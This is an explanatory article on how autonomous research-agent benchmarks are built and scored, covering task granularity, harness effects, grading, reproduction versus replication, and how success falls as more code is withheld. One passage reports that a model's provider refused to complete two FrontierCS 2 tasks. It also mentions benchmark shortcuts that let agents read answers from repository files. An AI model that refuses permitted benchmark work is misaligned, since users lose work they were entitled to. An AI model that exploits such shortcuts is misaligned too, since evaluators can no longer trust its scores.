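# Task granularity and metrics for benchmarking autonomous research agents

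## What is a research agent given in a benchmark task, and what must it return?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare systems. Some benchmarks take their tasks from scientific research. An agent may have to write one missing function in a paper's code, rerun a published analysis, rebuild an experiment from the paper's text, or find a better method than the paper's. The smallest of these tasks can take minutes, while *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 72 hours for a single task. This difference in size is called task granularity. It affects how hard a task is and which measure of success makes sense for it.

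A research agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that uses tools, such as a command line and a file editor, to carry out research over many steps. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if it chooses its own next action within at least one stage of the research. A chatbot does not count if a person pastes in a question, copies out the code and runs it, because the person is choosing the actions.

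A language model produces only text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that connects the model to a computer. It sends the model the instruction, and the model replies with a request, such as to open a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and sends the longer history back. This loop repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. One attempt by one agent at one task is a run; Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial".

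### A small invented task

Suppose a paper describes a program that sorts photographs of leaves into healthy and diseased. Of its 1,000 training photographs, 900 show healthy leaves, so a program that always answered "healthy" would be right 90% of the time and useless. The authors therefore make mistakes on the rare class count for more. The weight of class c is

w_c = N / (K × n_c)

where N is the number of photographs, K the number of classes and n_c the number of photographs in class c. Healthy leaves get 1,000 / (2 × 900) ≈ 0.56 and diseased leaves get 1,000 / (2 × 100) = 5.

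The authors' repository contains ten functions. The benchmark's builders delete the body of the one that computes the weights, leave its name in place, and strip the numerical results from the paper. They also give the agent a command that trains and tests the program in about four minutes. The agent must report the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on healthy leaves and the accuracy on diseased ones. The authors' complete code gives 0.80. The grader accepts any answer within 5% of that, so from 0.76 to 0.84. (AutoExperiment, a benchmark from Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, has real tasks of this shape.)

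A successful run might go like this:

1. **Read.** The agent lists the files, opens the paper, finds the formula, and opens the file with the gap.
2. **Edit.** It writes the missing function.
3. **Execute.** It runs the command, which crashes because the function returns a plain list where the training code needs an array.
4. **Inspect.** It reads the error message, changes one line and runs the command again. This time the program finishes and prints 0.79.
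5. **Submit.** It sends 0.79 in the required format, and the grader records a pass.

The agent could also have inverted the fraction, which gives weights of 1.8 and 0.2. The program would then train on the wrong weights without an error message and print a wrong result, perhaps 0.55, which the agent would submit. The grader can miss mistakes too, since an agent that ignored the formula would pass if equal weights happened to give 0.77.

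### The five parts of a task

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) defines a task as a starter repository, a description, a grader and an optional budget, and runs every task in an isolated environment. Changing any of these five parts can make the leaf task harder, even if the underlying paper stays the same.

| Part | In the leaf task | A harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Fill in the named function, run the command, report balanced accuracy | "Check the paper's main result" |
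| Starting materials | Paper, photographs, nine of ten functions | Paper and photographs only |
| Environment | All libraries installed | A bare machine |
| Budget | 30 minutes | Five minutes, enough for one execution |
| Grader | Reported number within 5% | Within 0.5%, plus a check of each function |

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) shows how large these effects can be. It used 45 test papers from computer science, medicine and social science, and kept the questions about each paper the same while varying what the agent received. An agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model, answered every question correctly for 60% of the papers when it was given the output of a successful run. The score was 58% when the agent got a recipe for building the software environment and had to run the code itself, and 21% when it got only the code, the data and the README file. Having to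 run a command therefore lowered the score by about two points, and having to set up the software and work out which command to run lowered it by about 36 more.

Those scores are now out of date. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that the best agent scored 100% on a corrected version of the hardest level, and the next four scored 97.4%. Outside machine learning, the environment is still a large part of the problem. The tasks in PaperBenchX need specialist simulators for antennas, optics or chemistry, and Wu and colleagues point out that a simulation can run to the end, print plausible numbers and still represent the wrong physical system.

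When Siegel and colleagues raised the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task on their training papers, GPT-4o's score rose only from 26% to 31%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did not improve. Successful runs had cost $0.54 on average and failed ones $2.59. The failing agents were mostly stuck, often repeatedly installing the same library, and a higher limit let them stay stuck for longer. A limit matters more when it cuts off an agent that is still making progress. With a five-minute limit on the leaf task, the crash in step 3 could have ended the run.

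The grader and the wording of the instruction can change a score even when the agent's work stays the same. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 78% on the hardest level under automatic grading. The CORE-Bench team then checked the answers by hand. They accepted answers on eight tasks where the grader had rejected tiny rounding differences or the question had more than one valid reading. They also dropped one task because its code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. These changes raised the score to 95%. Errors in tasks can also inflate scores. Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks at the hardest level with shortcuts, such as an answer already in a file in the repository.

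### The harness moves the score too

A benchmark score depends on the harness as well as the model, even though the harness is not part of the task. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), harness developers choose what goes into the model's context, how tool calls work, how the software interprets replies, when it retries, how it summarizes old history, and when it stops. Siegel and colleagues spent a few days adding some hints and an automatic check of the output file to a general-purpose harness, which raised the same model's score on their hardest level from 6.7% to 21.5%.

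No harness is best for every model. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the CORE-Bench team's own harness, and later 78% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code (42%) than in CORE-Agent (51%), according to Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. In the 2026 results of Nadgir and colleagues, CORE-Agent produced both the best score (100%, with Opus 4.6) and the worst (51.3%, with GPT-5.4). GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex.

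Evidence from ordinary programming tasks suggests that the harness has a much smaller effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks account for 32% of the variance in success, differences between models for 2.7%, and differences between harnesses for 0.3%. The harness mainly changed how many tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) the models used. One model used twice as many per solved task in one harness as in another. Averaging may explain part of the disagreement about the size of the effect, because a harness that helps one model and hurts another can show little effect overall. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that the direction of the effect does change with the model. It is therefore safest to treat a score as describing a model and a harness together, on a given version of a task.

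### What the agent hands back

In the leaf task, the agent returns one number. The number is easy to grade, but the grader cannot tell whether the agent computed or guessed it, so the builders had to remove the results from the paper.

Wu and colleagues leave the published results visible but require a submission that is harder to fake. The agent must return a complete code package with a single script that runs everything. The evaluators delete all existing outputs, run the script in a clean environment without internet access, and score only what it produces there. The agent's written report can point to evidence but cannot replace it. The agent never sees the scoring criteria or the experts' solution.

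Tasks that ask the agent to improve on a paper have no single right answer to withhold. In ResearchGym, the agent receives the repository without the paper's new method and must devise a method of its own. It returns the state of its working folder, which the grader scores with the paper's evaluation scripts. The agent can call the grader while it works. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) uses a similar setup for 48 tasks. The agent starts with the paper, its code, the dataset and target scores, and can request intermediate scores as it works.

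### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction here means obtaining a paper's result by running its authors' code on their data. Replication means obtaining the result by writing new code from the paper's description. Kim and colleagues use the terms the same way. The leaf task is between the two but close to reproduction, because the agent is given nine of the authors' ten functions. If it were given none of them, the task would be replication.

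Other fields use these words differently, sometimes with opposite meanings. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) sorts the literature into authors who make no distinction, authors who call rerunning the original code "reproduction", and authors who call it "replication". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) belonged to the last group until it swapped its two terms in August 2020, according to *Stability is Stable* (2023). *How to Measure the Reproducibility of System-oriented IR Experiments* (2020) still follows the ACM's old definitions.

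Definitions of replication also differ over data. The US National Academies, whose definitions *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) quotes, reserve "replicability" for studies that each obtain their own data. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a social science benchmark, similarly does not give the agent the new data. An agent that rewrites the leaf code but trains on the original photographs has replicated the paper in the sense used here, but not in the National Academies' stricter sense. Wu and colleagues use "reproduction" for tasks in which the agent gets none of the original code, which are called replications here. It is worth checking what the agent received before comparing scores reported under either term.

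### Outcome, parts and process

Outcome measures concern the final result, such as whether the reported number fell between 0.76 and 0.84. The agent's own statement is not enough. In Anthropic's example, an agent announces that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Measures of the parts give credit for pieces of the work. The run with the upside-down fraction fails on outcome, but it might earn two points out of three because the function exists and the command finishes. Longer tasks use a rubric, which is a list of separately graded requirements with weights. The median task in PaperBenchX has 38 requirements. These scores depend on what counts as completing a part. Garikaparthi and colleagues count a sub-task as complete when the agent produces valid results for it, even if the results are poor. Their GPT-5 agent completed 26.5% of sub-tasks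 on average but beat the supplied baselines in only one run out of 15.

Process measures record how much time, money and how many tokens an agent used, and how many executions and tool calls it made. The successful leaf run took two executions and perhaps eleven minutes. On their own, these figures are a weak guide to quality. In PaperBenchX, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 113 turns (exchanges between model and harness) per task and GPT-6 Astra averaged 349, in different harnesses, but their average rubric scores were almost the same, at 58% and 59%.

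These measures can differ more on larger tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of writing any one function of the leaf paper correctly, it succeeds 90% of the time when one function is missing. When all ten are missing, and if its mistakes are independent, it gets everything right only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time, even though 90% of its functions are correct on average. Real mistakes are not independent, since an agent can find and repair some of them, and one misreading of the paper can spoil several functions at once. But the gap also appears in practice. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent that Wu and colleagues tested, earned 59% of the available credit but reached their 90% threshold for a full result on only 13 of 93 tasks. Across all ten agents, 304 submissions scored at least 80% both on setting up the scientific model and on executing it, but only 53 of those reached the threshold for the whole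 study.

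## How can research tasks be ordered from one function to a whole study?

Research tasks are usually ordered by how much of the study the agent has to supply. Most benchmarks fit one of the six levels below, although the boundaries are loose and the order is partly conventional.

### The six levels

The smallest task is to write a single function. *SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 such tasks, drawn from 36 papers on natural language processing. The agent is given a paper's description of an algorithm, the name and inputs of the function to write, the rest of the repository, and the literature the paper cites. The grader inserts the agent's function into the repository and runs ten test cases. The function passes if its output matches that of the paper's original code on all ten.

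Even a task this small involves a lot of searching. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in these early-2025 tests, wrote only 7% of the functions correctly when given just the algorithm's description and the function's name and inputs. Tools for searching the repository and the web and for running code raised this to 32%, and tools for searching the paper and its references raised it to 39%. Without tools, the model used only about 9% of the repository code that the original functions relied on. It could often follow the algorithm but could not look up which helper functions already existed.

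When several functions are missing, the functions the agent writes must also work together. AutoExperiment, the benchmark that the leaf example is modeled on, removes one to five functions from a working repository and checks the experiment's results in the same way.

At the next level, the agent runs a paper's released code. The code is complete, but the agent has to get it working, as at the hardest level of CORE-Bench. To set the correct answers, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times. The grader accepts a number if it falls in the range expected for another run, based on those three. To pass, the agent must answer every question about a paper correctly.

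CORE-Bench is now saturated, meaning the best agents score too close to the maximum for the differences between them to mean much. The corrected version has only 39 tasks, and a single task separates the best agent from the next four. Nadgir and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the top five.

This does not mean that agents can reproduce any paper that comes with code. Siegel and colleagues chose their 90 papers from 5,090 projects on CodeOcean, a site where researchers publish code in runnable form. They left out code that ran for 45 minutes or more, took up 10 GB or more, or needed a complicated command. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticizes this as a selection bias toward projects that are already reproducible. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* adds that the tasks require only a few specific results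 from a paper.

When the task is one experiment, the agent has to write the experiment as well as run it. The instruction can be quite precise, as in *AutoReproduce* (2025), which gives its agent a paper, a dataset, an evaluation metric and the location of the data. *AutoRecLab* (2026), a system for research on recommendation software, starts from a short description. Given a prompt to compare several ways of turning film ratings into positive or negative signals, it derived 22 requirements, wrote 169 lines of code and produced the plots, for $0.76 in model fees.

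Grading is harder here because there may be no published number to match. In another test of AutoRecLab, eight of nine runs produced bug-free code and plots, but a badly designed experiment can also run without bugs. EXP-Bench takes its experiments from published AI papers, so the grader has results to compare with. RE-Bench avoids the problem by having agents improve a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that RE-Bench has seven machine-learning engineering problems, scores them automatically, and compares agents with human experts under time limits.

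Replicating a whole paper from its text comes next. PaperBench tests this for machine learning and PaperBenchX for fields such as optics and chemistry. Both grade with rubrics because a single pass-or-fail grade would leave out most of what happened during such a long task.

Open-ended research has no answer key. Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each paper contained an answer to its question, but that answer was not online, and a different one could have been just as good. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for GPUs, and web access to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

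OpenAI draws a similar line between well-defined tasks and research as a whole. In 2026 it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

### How long the levels take

In this table, "measured" means someone recorded the figure, and "limit" means the researchers set it as a maximum. A "guess" is an order of magnitude inferred from the size of the task alone.

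| Level | Human time | Agent time, compute or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single function | Under an hour to a few hours (guess) | Minutes (guess) |
| Several functions | A few hours to a day (guess) | About 11 minutes per run with GPT-4o (measured); 30 minutes (limit) |
| Running released code | Under three hours in 20 of 25 attempts (measured) | Under 45 minutes to execute the code (limit) |
| One experiment | A day to a week (guess) | About $1 in model fees for a small one (measured) |
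| Whole paper | Weeks (guess) | 72 hours in PaperBenchX (limit) |
| Open-ended research | Months (reported, not timed) | Six days and $3,000 for model use, plus GPUs (limit) |

The only measured human times are for running released code. Nadgir and colleagues had five people with master's degrees in data science reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. The 25 attempts without an agent lasted about 2.1 times as long as those with one, but five of them reached the three-hour limit, so their true average is unknown. The five people were also authors of the study, and they chose papers whose code they expected to run in under 45 minutes.

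The time needed to build a benchmark task doesn't measure how long the task takes to solve. Xiang and colleagues needed about 12 hours per paper to prepare their single-function tasks, including the time to rewrite the repository so that the algorithm sat in one function. Someone who only had to write that function would probably need much less time.

### What makes a task large

A task can be large in several ways, though the six levels treat size as one quantity. The amount of withheld code is the easiest to measure, but two functions of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty if an agent can infer one from the surrounding code and must work out the other from the paper.

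A vague instruction leaves more decisions to the agent. "Report balanced accuracy on the test photographs" leaves almost none, while "check the paper's main result" requires the agent to decide which result is the main one and what would count as confirming it. Vagueness can also be a mistake in the benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues found a CORE-Bench task that asked for the best accuracy on "a test dataset" without making clear which one.

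Setting up the environment can take more work than the research itself. Nadgir and colleagues examined the 25 attempts in which a person worked with an agent and counted 122 obstacles that delayed the agent. Of these, 74 arose during set-up, 40 while the code was running, and 8 when the agent was extracting or reporting results.

The choice of experiment hardly matters at the three smallest levels, where the authors have already made it, but it can decide the outcome of open-ended research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested proposed directions close to those of the human authors but rejected them after trying them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets.

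Compute adds to the size of a task because it makes each attempt slower and more expensive, so benchmark builders often reduce it. Kim and colleagues shortened some training runs in AutoExperiment, then compared the short and full versions on 92 attempts. About 96% of the attempts that passed the short version also passed the full one. A shortened task can therefore test the code well, but it does not test whether the agent can plan around an experiment that takes a week.

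How soon errors become visible also matters. A crash appears at once, while a wrong number may look normal. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures on CORE-Bench, and in the largest group, 18 cases, the agent computed the wrong thing or reported the wrong quantity. In open-ended research, the error may be a poor choice of dataset, and it can take an expert to notice.

These dimensions can put the same two tasks in opposite orders. Compare writing one well-specified function with running a complete but badly documented repository:

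| Dimension | Write one function | Run the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Code withheld | One function | None |
| Instruction | Exact inputs and outputs | "Reproduce this number" |
| Environment | Ready to use | The agent must build it |
| Choice of experiment | None | None, once the agent finds the right script |
| Compute | Usually seconds or minutes | Up to 45 minutes in CORE-Bench |
| Visibility of errors | Quick, if the agent writes a test | Quick for crashes, slow for a wrong script or setting |

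Writing a function is a larger task than running a repository when tasks are ordered by how much code is withheld, but a smaller one when they are ordered by how much of the environment the agent has to deal with. One CORE-Bench task requires a single number from an analysis of how cells respond to drugs, and all the code is provided. Claude Opus 4.5 needed 195 messages to succeed at it in one harness, because it had to resolve conflicts between package versions and patch the paper's code for a newer version of R before it could run the analysis. In another harness, GPT-5.4 got the code to work, computed four similar numbers and reported the wrong one.

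Running released code is the third level here because, with set-up, it often takes longer than writing a function or two. It would come first if the levels were ordered only by how much code is withheld from the agent.

An agent can also change the kind of task it is doing. If it rewrites code that will not run instead of repairing it, it turns a reproduction into a small replication. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents succeeded in 95% of runs in which they repaired the cause of the problem, but in only 68% of runs in which they rewrote the code. The gap was almost the same on the 26 papers for which both approaches occurred, which suggests that it was not mainly due to agents rewriting code more often for harder papers.

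### The research work that these levels leave out

All six levels describe a single assignment, but researchers also do much that nobody assigns them. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to list everything the job involves at a leading AI company. It is modeled on the US government's O\*NET database, which describes the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. The database's entry for computer researchers is too broad to be much use here. One of its tasks, analyzing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, covers almost anything an AI engineer does.

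The taxonomy has six categories, which Envisioning lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category has inputs and outputs. For Run, the input might be a finished benchmark with its supporting software, and the output a set of results. The categories divide into subcategories and then into more than 60 tasks. Epoch AI's rule was to split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times.

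Each task has a rating for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the work while a person leads and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The ratings are the researchers' judgments, and Epoch AI calls them quite subjective.

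The six levels cover these categories unevenly. Build is covered best, since every level except running released code requires the agent to write something new. Analyze often means only reading the right number from the output. Design first appears at the single-experiment level, although the person who writes the instruction may already have chosen the dataset and the comparison. Communicate matters mainly in open-ended research, where reviewers grade the paper.

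Benchmarks leave out most of what Epoch AI includes under Run. In a benchmark, running an experiment usually means starting a program and waiting for it to finish. Epoch AI also includes watching large training runs for problems and restoring them when they fail, keeping big computer clusters working, and keeping models available to the public. These tasks can last for weeks and need expensive hardware, so they are hard to turn into a repeatable test.

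Only open-ended research includes Decide, and only in part. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents the research question, so the agents never had to decide whether it was worth asking. Each agent also had only one project, whereas Epoch AI points out that real research can involve coordinating five projects at once, with a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success.

A high score at all six levels would therefore still leave much of the job untested. A benchmark could also test human tasks that AI research may not need. Epoch AI suggests that AI systems might not need to write summary memos if they can share results in other ways, and that future AI research might not resemble the human workflow at all.

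### Removing parts of one paper, or sorting different papers

Benchmarks can order tasks in two main ways. The first is to take a single paper and remove more and more of the material provided with it. AutoExperiment removes functions, and CORE-Bench removes outputs and set-up instructions. The second is to collect different papers and sort them by what is available, so a paper with working code becomes a reproduction task and one without code becomes a replication task.

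Removing parts from the same paper gives the cleaner comparison. The subject, data and correct answer stay the same, so if success falls, the missing material is the likely cause. But removing more parts can also increase the number of tests. In AutoExperiment, the agent must pass a test for every experiment that depends on any of the missing functions. There are 6.08 tests on average with one function missing and 11.55 with five missing. If an agent had a 98% chance of passing each test and the tests were independent, its chance of passing them all would fall from 0.98^6.08 ≈ 88% to 0.98^11.55 ≈ 79%, even if the extra functions were no harder to write. Real tests are not independent, since one wrong function can make several fail, so the true effect is probably smaller.

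This method also needs papers with good code and results that can be replicated, which limits the choice. AutoExperiment draws all 85 of its functions from four machine-learning papers that other researchers had already replicated. Removing material from a finished study also cannot produce a fully open-ended task, because the research question and usually the method have already been chosen.

Sorting different papers can cover a wider range, including papers whose authors never released code, fields with unusual software, and questions that nobody has answered in print. But papers with working code also differ from other papers in ways besides the code. When Siegel and colleagues analyzed a 2022 reproducibility challenge in machine learning, only 18 of 28 papers with code and data were completely reproducible. For six of the 28, participants could not fully reproduce the results even after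 talking to the authors, and CORE-Bench leaves such papers out.

Scores from different levels are hard to compare, even for the same model. GPT-4o wrote 27% of the functions correctly in SciReplicate-Bench and passed 21% of the tasks at CORE-Bench's hardest level. The two benchmarks used different papers, harnesses and graders, so the gap does not show that running code was harder for GPT-4o than writing a function.

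Sorting tasks by level makes it possible to test whether success at one level carries over to other fields. Nadgir and colleagues kept the task of running released code but moved it mostly to engineering, physics and economics. Twelve agents, all using the Codex harness, scored between 84% and 100% on the 19 new tasks, compared with 85% to 97% on the 39 tasks from the original fields. Each new task is worth about five percentage points, so a moderate difference between fields could easily go unnoticed.

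## How fast does success fall as more of the work is left to the agent?

Agents succeed less often when they have to do more of the work, but the size of the drop varies greatly between benchmarks. Other things usually change too, such as the papers, the number of tests or the time allowed per unit of work, and these can make the drop look larger or smaller than it is.

### Scoring the parts and the whole of one problem

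One way to measure the drop is to score the same problem twice, once by its parts and once as a whole. *SciCode* (2024) presents a scientific programming benchmark that allows this, with 80 problems from mathematics and the natural sciences divided into 338 sub-problems. Most of the problems come from scripts that scientists use in their daily work. The test set contains 65 of the problems, with 288 sub-problems.

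The sub-problems build on one another. According to *SciCode-Verified* (2026), a model may have to derive a result, choose a numerical method and then implement it. Berkeley Lab's *About SciCode* says a problem counts as solved only if all its sub-problems are correct.

SciCode's own leaderboard gives both rates for models from 2024. The counts in brackets follow from the percentages.

| Model | Sub-problems solved | Whole problems solved |
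|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 28.5% (82 of 288) | 7.7% (5 of 65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.0% (75) | 4.6% (3) |
| GPT-4o | 25.0% (72) | 1.5% (1) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 17.0% (49) | 1.5% (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.0% (49) | 0% (0) |

GPT-4o solved a quarter of the sub-problems but finished only one whole problem. The models also rank differently on the two measures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only three more sub-problems than GPT-4o but finished three problems, while Claude 3 Sonnet solved 23 fewer than GPT-4o and also finished one. With so few problems finished, a chance success or failure on one sub-problem can change a model's rank.

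It is hard to tell whether newer models have closed the gap. Epoch AI takes its SciCode scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which reports only the share of sub-problems solved. Scores from different testers also may not be comparable. Berkeley Lab, for example, departs from the standard set-up by giving models a detailed description of the mathematics and theory behind each problem, which helps small models in particular.

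*SciCode-Verified* found that some of the failures also came from defects in SciCode, which made models look weaker than they were. Such defects can lower the whole-problem rate more than the sub-problem rate. If a model's work is correct but one test is faulty, the model loses one of 288 sub-problems (0.3 percentage points) and one of 65 whole problems (1.5 points).

### Removing more functions from the same code

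SciCode changes the scoring but not the work, whereas AutoExperiment varies the work by removing one to five functions at a time from a working repository. Its four machine-learning papers cover image generation, guiding models with explanations, explaining image classifiers, and fairness in recommendations. The 85 removable functions average 26 lines of code and about 16 calls to other functions.

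The tasks work like the leaf example, except that the agent must come within 5% of the original result on every experiment that depends on a missing function. Kim and colleagues limited each run to 50 actions, 30 minutes and $1 of model use. They tested all 85 tasks with one missing function and up to 100 randomly selected tasks for each larger number of missing functions.

| Model | One function missing (85 tasks) | Two functions missing (94 tasks) |
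|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% |

With five functions missing, most of the four models tested passed almost nothing. The percentages come from a 2025 paper and are out of date, since newer models have replaced all four. The pattern is still informative because few other benchmarks vary the amount of missing code in such small steps.

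Most of the drop from one function to two, which Kim and colleagues call "precipitous", is what one would expect when an agent has to get two functions right instead of one. An agent with a 36.5% chance of getting each function right, independently, would get both right only 13% of the time. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation gives 10.1%, close to the 9.6% observed. The results therefore do not show that each function became much harder to write once another was missing.

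The fixed budget may also account for some of the drop. When five functions are missing instead of one, the agent has more code to write and almost twice as many experiments to run, but the limits on actions, time and money stay the same. An agent could run out of time or actions even if it could have written all the code. Repeating the test with a budget that grows with the task could separate the two causes.

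The mix of papers probably changes too. The number of ways to choose n functions from a paper grows much faster for papers with many functions. One of the four papers has 33 functions, and the number of ways to choose five of them is

C(33, 5) = 33! / (5! × 28!) = 237,336

The four papers allow 275,990 combinations of five functions. The largest paper therefore supplies 39% of the single-function tasks but 86% of the possible five-function tasks. If the random selection gave every combination the same chance, most of the tasks with five missing functions came from that paper. Part of the drop could then reflect how hard that paper is. Giving each paper the same share of tasks at every level would remove this problem.

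### What helps when more code is missing

The paper's text hardly mattered when only one function was missing. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of these tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, a difference of one task out of 85. Kim and colleagues found that the agent could often infer the missing function from the code around it. It also tended to imitate that code's style more than it followed the paper.

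When more functions were missing, the agent had less code to infer from. Without the paper, its pass rate fell faster, and it passed no tasks once four functions were missing. The paper therefore seems to become more useful as more code is removed, but the evidence is limited. Even with the paper, GPT-4o passed only about eight of the 94 tasks with two functions missing, so any advantage at four functions can involve only a few tasks.

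Letting the agent choose its next step made a larger difference. Kim and colleagues compared their agents with a fixed pipeline that retrieved relevant text and code, filled in the function, and ran the experiment. GPT-4o passed 8.3% of tasks in the fixed pipeline and 35.3% as an agent. For o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the rates were 27.8% and 33.3%. Both of o3-mini's rates and GPT-4o's 8.3% correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 36, but not out of 85. If the set had 36 tasks, o3-mini passed only two more as an agent.

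Debugging explains part of the advantage. The agents' first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time. In 29.1% of runs, the agent turned crashing code into code that ran, and in 18.6% the repaired code was also correct. The fixed pipeline had no further debugging steps, so a crash usually ended the attempt. Its attempts crashed 66.7% of the time with o3-mini and 75.0% with the larger o1.

Extra reasoning before writing the code raised pass rates to a peak, after which more reasoning brought no further gain. In the fixed pipeline, o3-mini's pass rate rose from 8.3% with no reasoning to a peak of 27.8%, and o1's rose from 11.1% to 22.2%. Allowing an agent more interactions raised the rate to about 38.9%, so the fixed limit of 50 actions is more of a concern for the larger tasks, where the agent has more code to debug.

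### Deleting a paper's whole contribution

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 48 tasks from 13 areas of computer science, including databases, cryptography and robotics. All but one start from code that a paper's authors released. The benchmark removes all the code that implements the paper's main idea, leaves everything it depends on in place, and requires the agent to write something better than the authors' version.

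One task comes from SVG-EAR, a method for generating video faster. Video models spend most of their time on attention, the step that relates the parts of a video to one another. SVG-EAR calculates some of these relations exactly and estimates the rest. Mang and colleagues deleted the code that chooses which relations to calculate exactly and does the calculations, but the rest of the program still calls the missing functions. The agent may edit only the files that held the deleted code.

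To pass, the agent's version must take at most 0.96 times as long as the authors' version, and three measures of image quality must stay within narrow limits of the authors' results. Any method that meets these requirements would pass, but an exact copy of the authors' code would fail because it would be no faster. The task therefore tests whether an agent can improve on the paper rather than replicate it.

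The agent has five hours, during which it can submit code and see its score on a set of development cases. Many tasks allow 100 submissions, but some that train a model allow only three. At the end, the agent chooses one version, and the grader tests it on cases the agent hasn't seen. The agent has no internet access, so it can't download the authors' code.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%), with one run per task. Each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half, and all 12 agents failed the same 16 tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that the leaderboard covered 20 models by December 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 was still first with 28, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon with 26 each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 24, and GPT-6 Astra with 22. No other model passed more than 11.

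Argon's result shows how uncertain these counts are. In the October paper it passed at most 23 tasks, and its provider refused to complete two others. Passing both would have brought it to only 25, so at least one more task must have turned out differently in the later evaluation. A lead of two or three tasks is therefore weak evidence of which agent is better.

An agent passes only if its code meets the threshold on every measure in every test case, so some near misses count as failures. No agent passed the SVG-EAR task, but GPT-6 Astra came close. Its code ran faster than the authors' on every video clip, and its output was, on average, closer to the result of calculating everything exactly. It failed because image quality was too low in two clips. Across the benchmark, most runs with a better overall score than the authors' code still failed on at least one measure or test case.

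The pass rate also hides differences between successful runs. In a cryptography task, the agent had to speed up private lookups, which let someone read one entry in a database without revealing which one. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a long list of values in each reply with two checksums (short values for recovering missing data). This reduced the lookup size by 27%, according to Faisal. Most agents passed this task, but none of the others reduced the size nearly as much. Mang and colleagues noticed the idea only when they read the code.

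To compare agents and tasks on one scale, Mang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the runs. It gives the chance that an agent beats the authors' code on one measure as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + u − β))

where θ is the agent's strength, β is the difficulty of that measure, and u is how much better or worse the run went than is usual for that agent. In an average run (u = 0), an agent whose strength equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. To pass the task, it must beat every measure in the same run. The median task turned out to be about as difficult as the strongest agent could pass half the time. The estimates for single tasks are too uncertain to rank the tasks by difficulty.

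Claude Opus 5.5 passes 58% of FrontierCS 2 tasks with a whole contribution missing, while earlier agents passed almost none with five functions missing. But the FrontierCS 2 agents are much newer, have ten times as long, get scores as they work, and can choose their own method. The amount of deleted code alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. These results can't show how fast success falls with current agents, because FrontierCS 2 has no versions of the same tasks with only part of the contribution deleted.

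### Papers with and without released code

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used more recent agents than AutoExperiment and varied the amount of work differently. It left each paper's released materials unchanged and sorted 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, into three tiers. The first two tiers test reproduction and the third tests replication.

| Tier | What the authors released | Papers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best agent in the tier |
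|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained model weights | 34 | 14 (41%) | 41% |
| Retrain | Code and data, so the agent must train the model | 33 | 9 (27%) | 27% |
| Reimplement | No code, so the agent must write the method | 33 | 4 (12%) | 15% (Muse Spark 1.2) |

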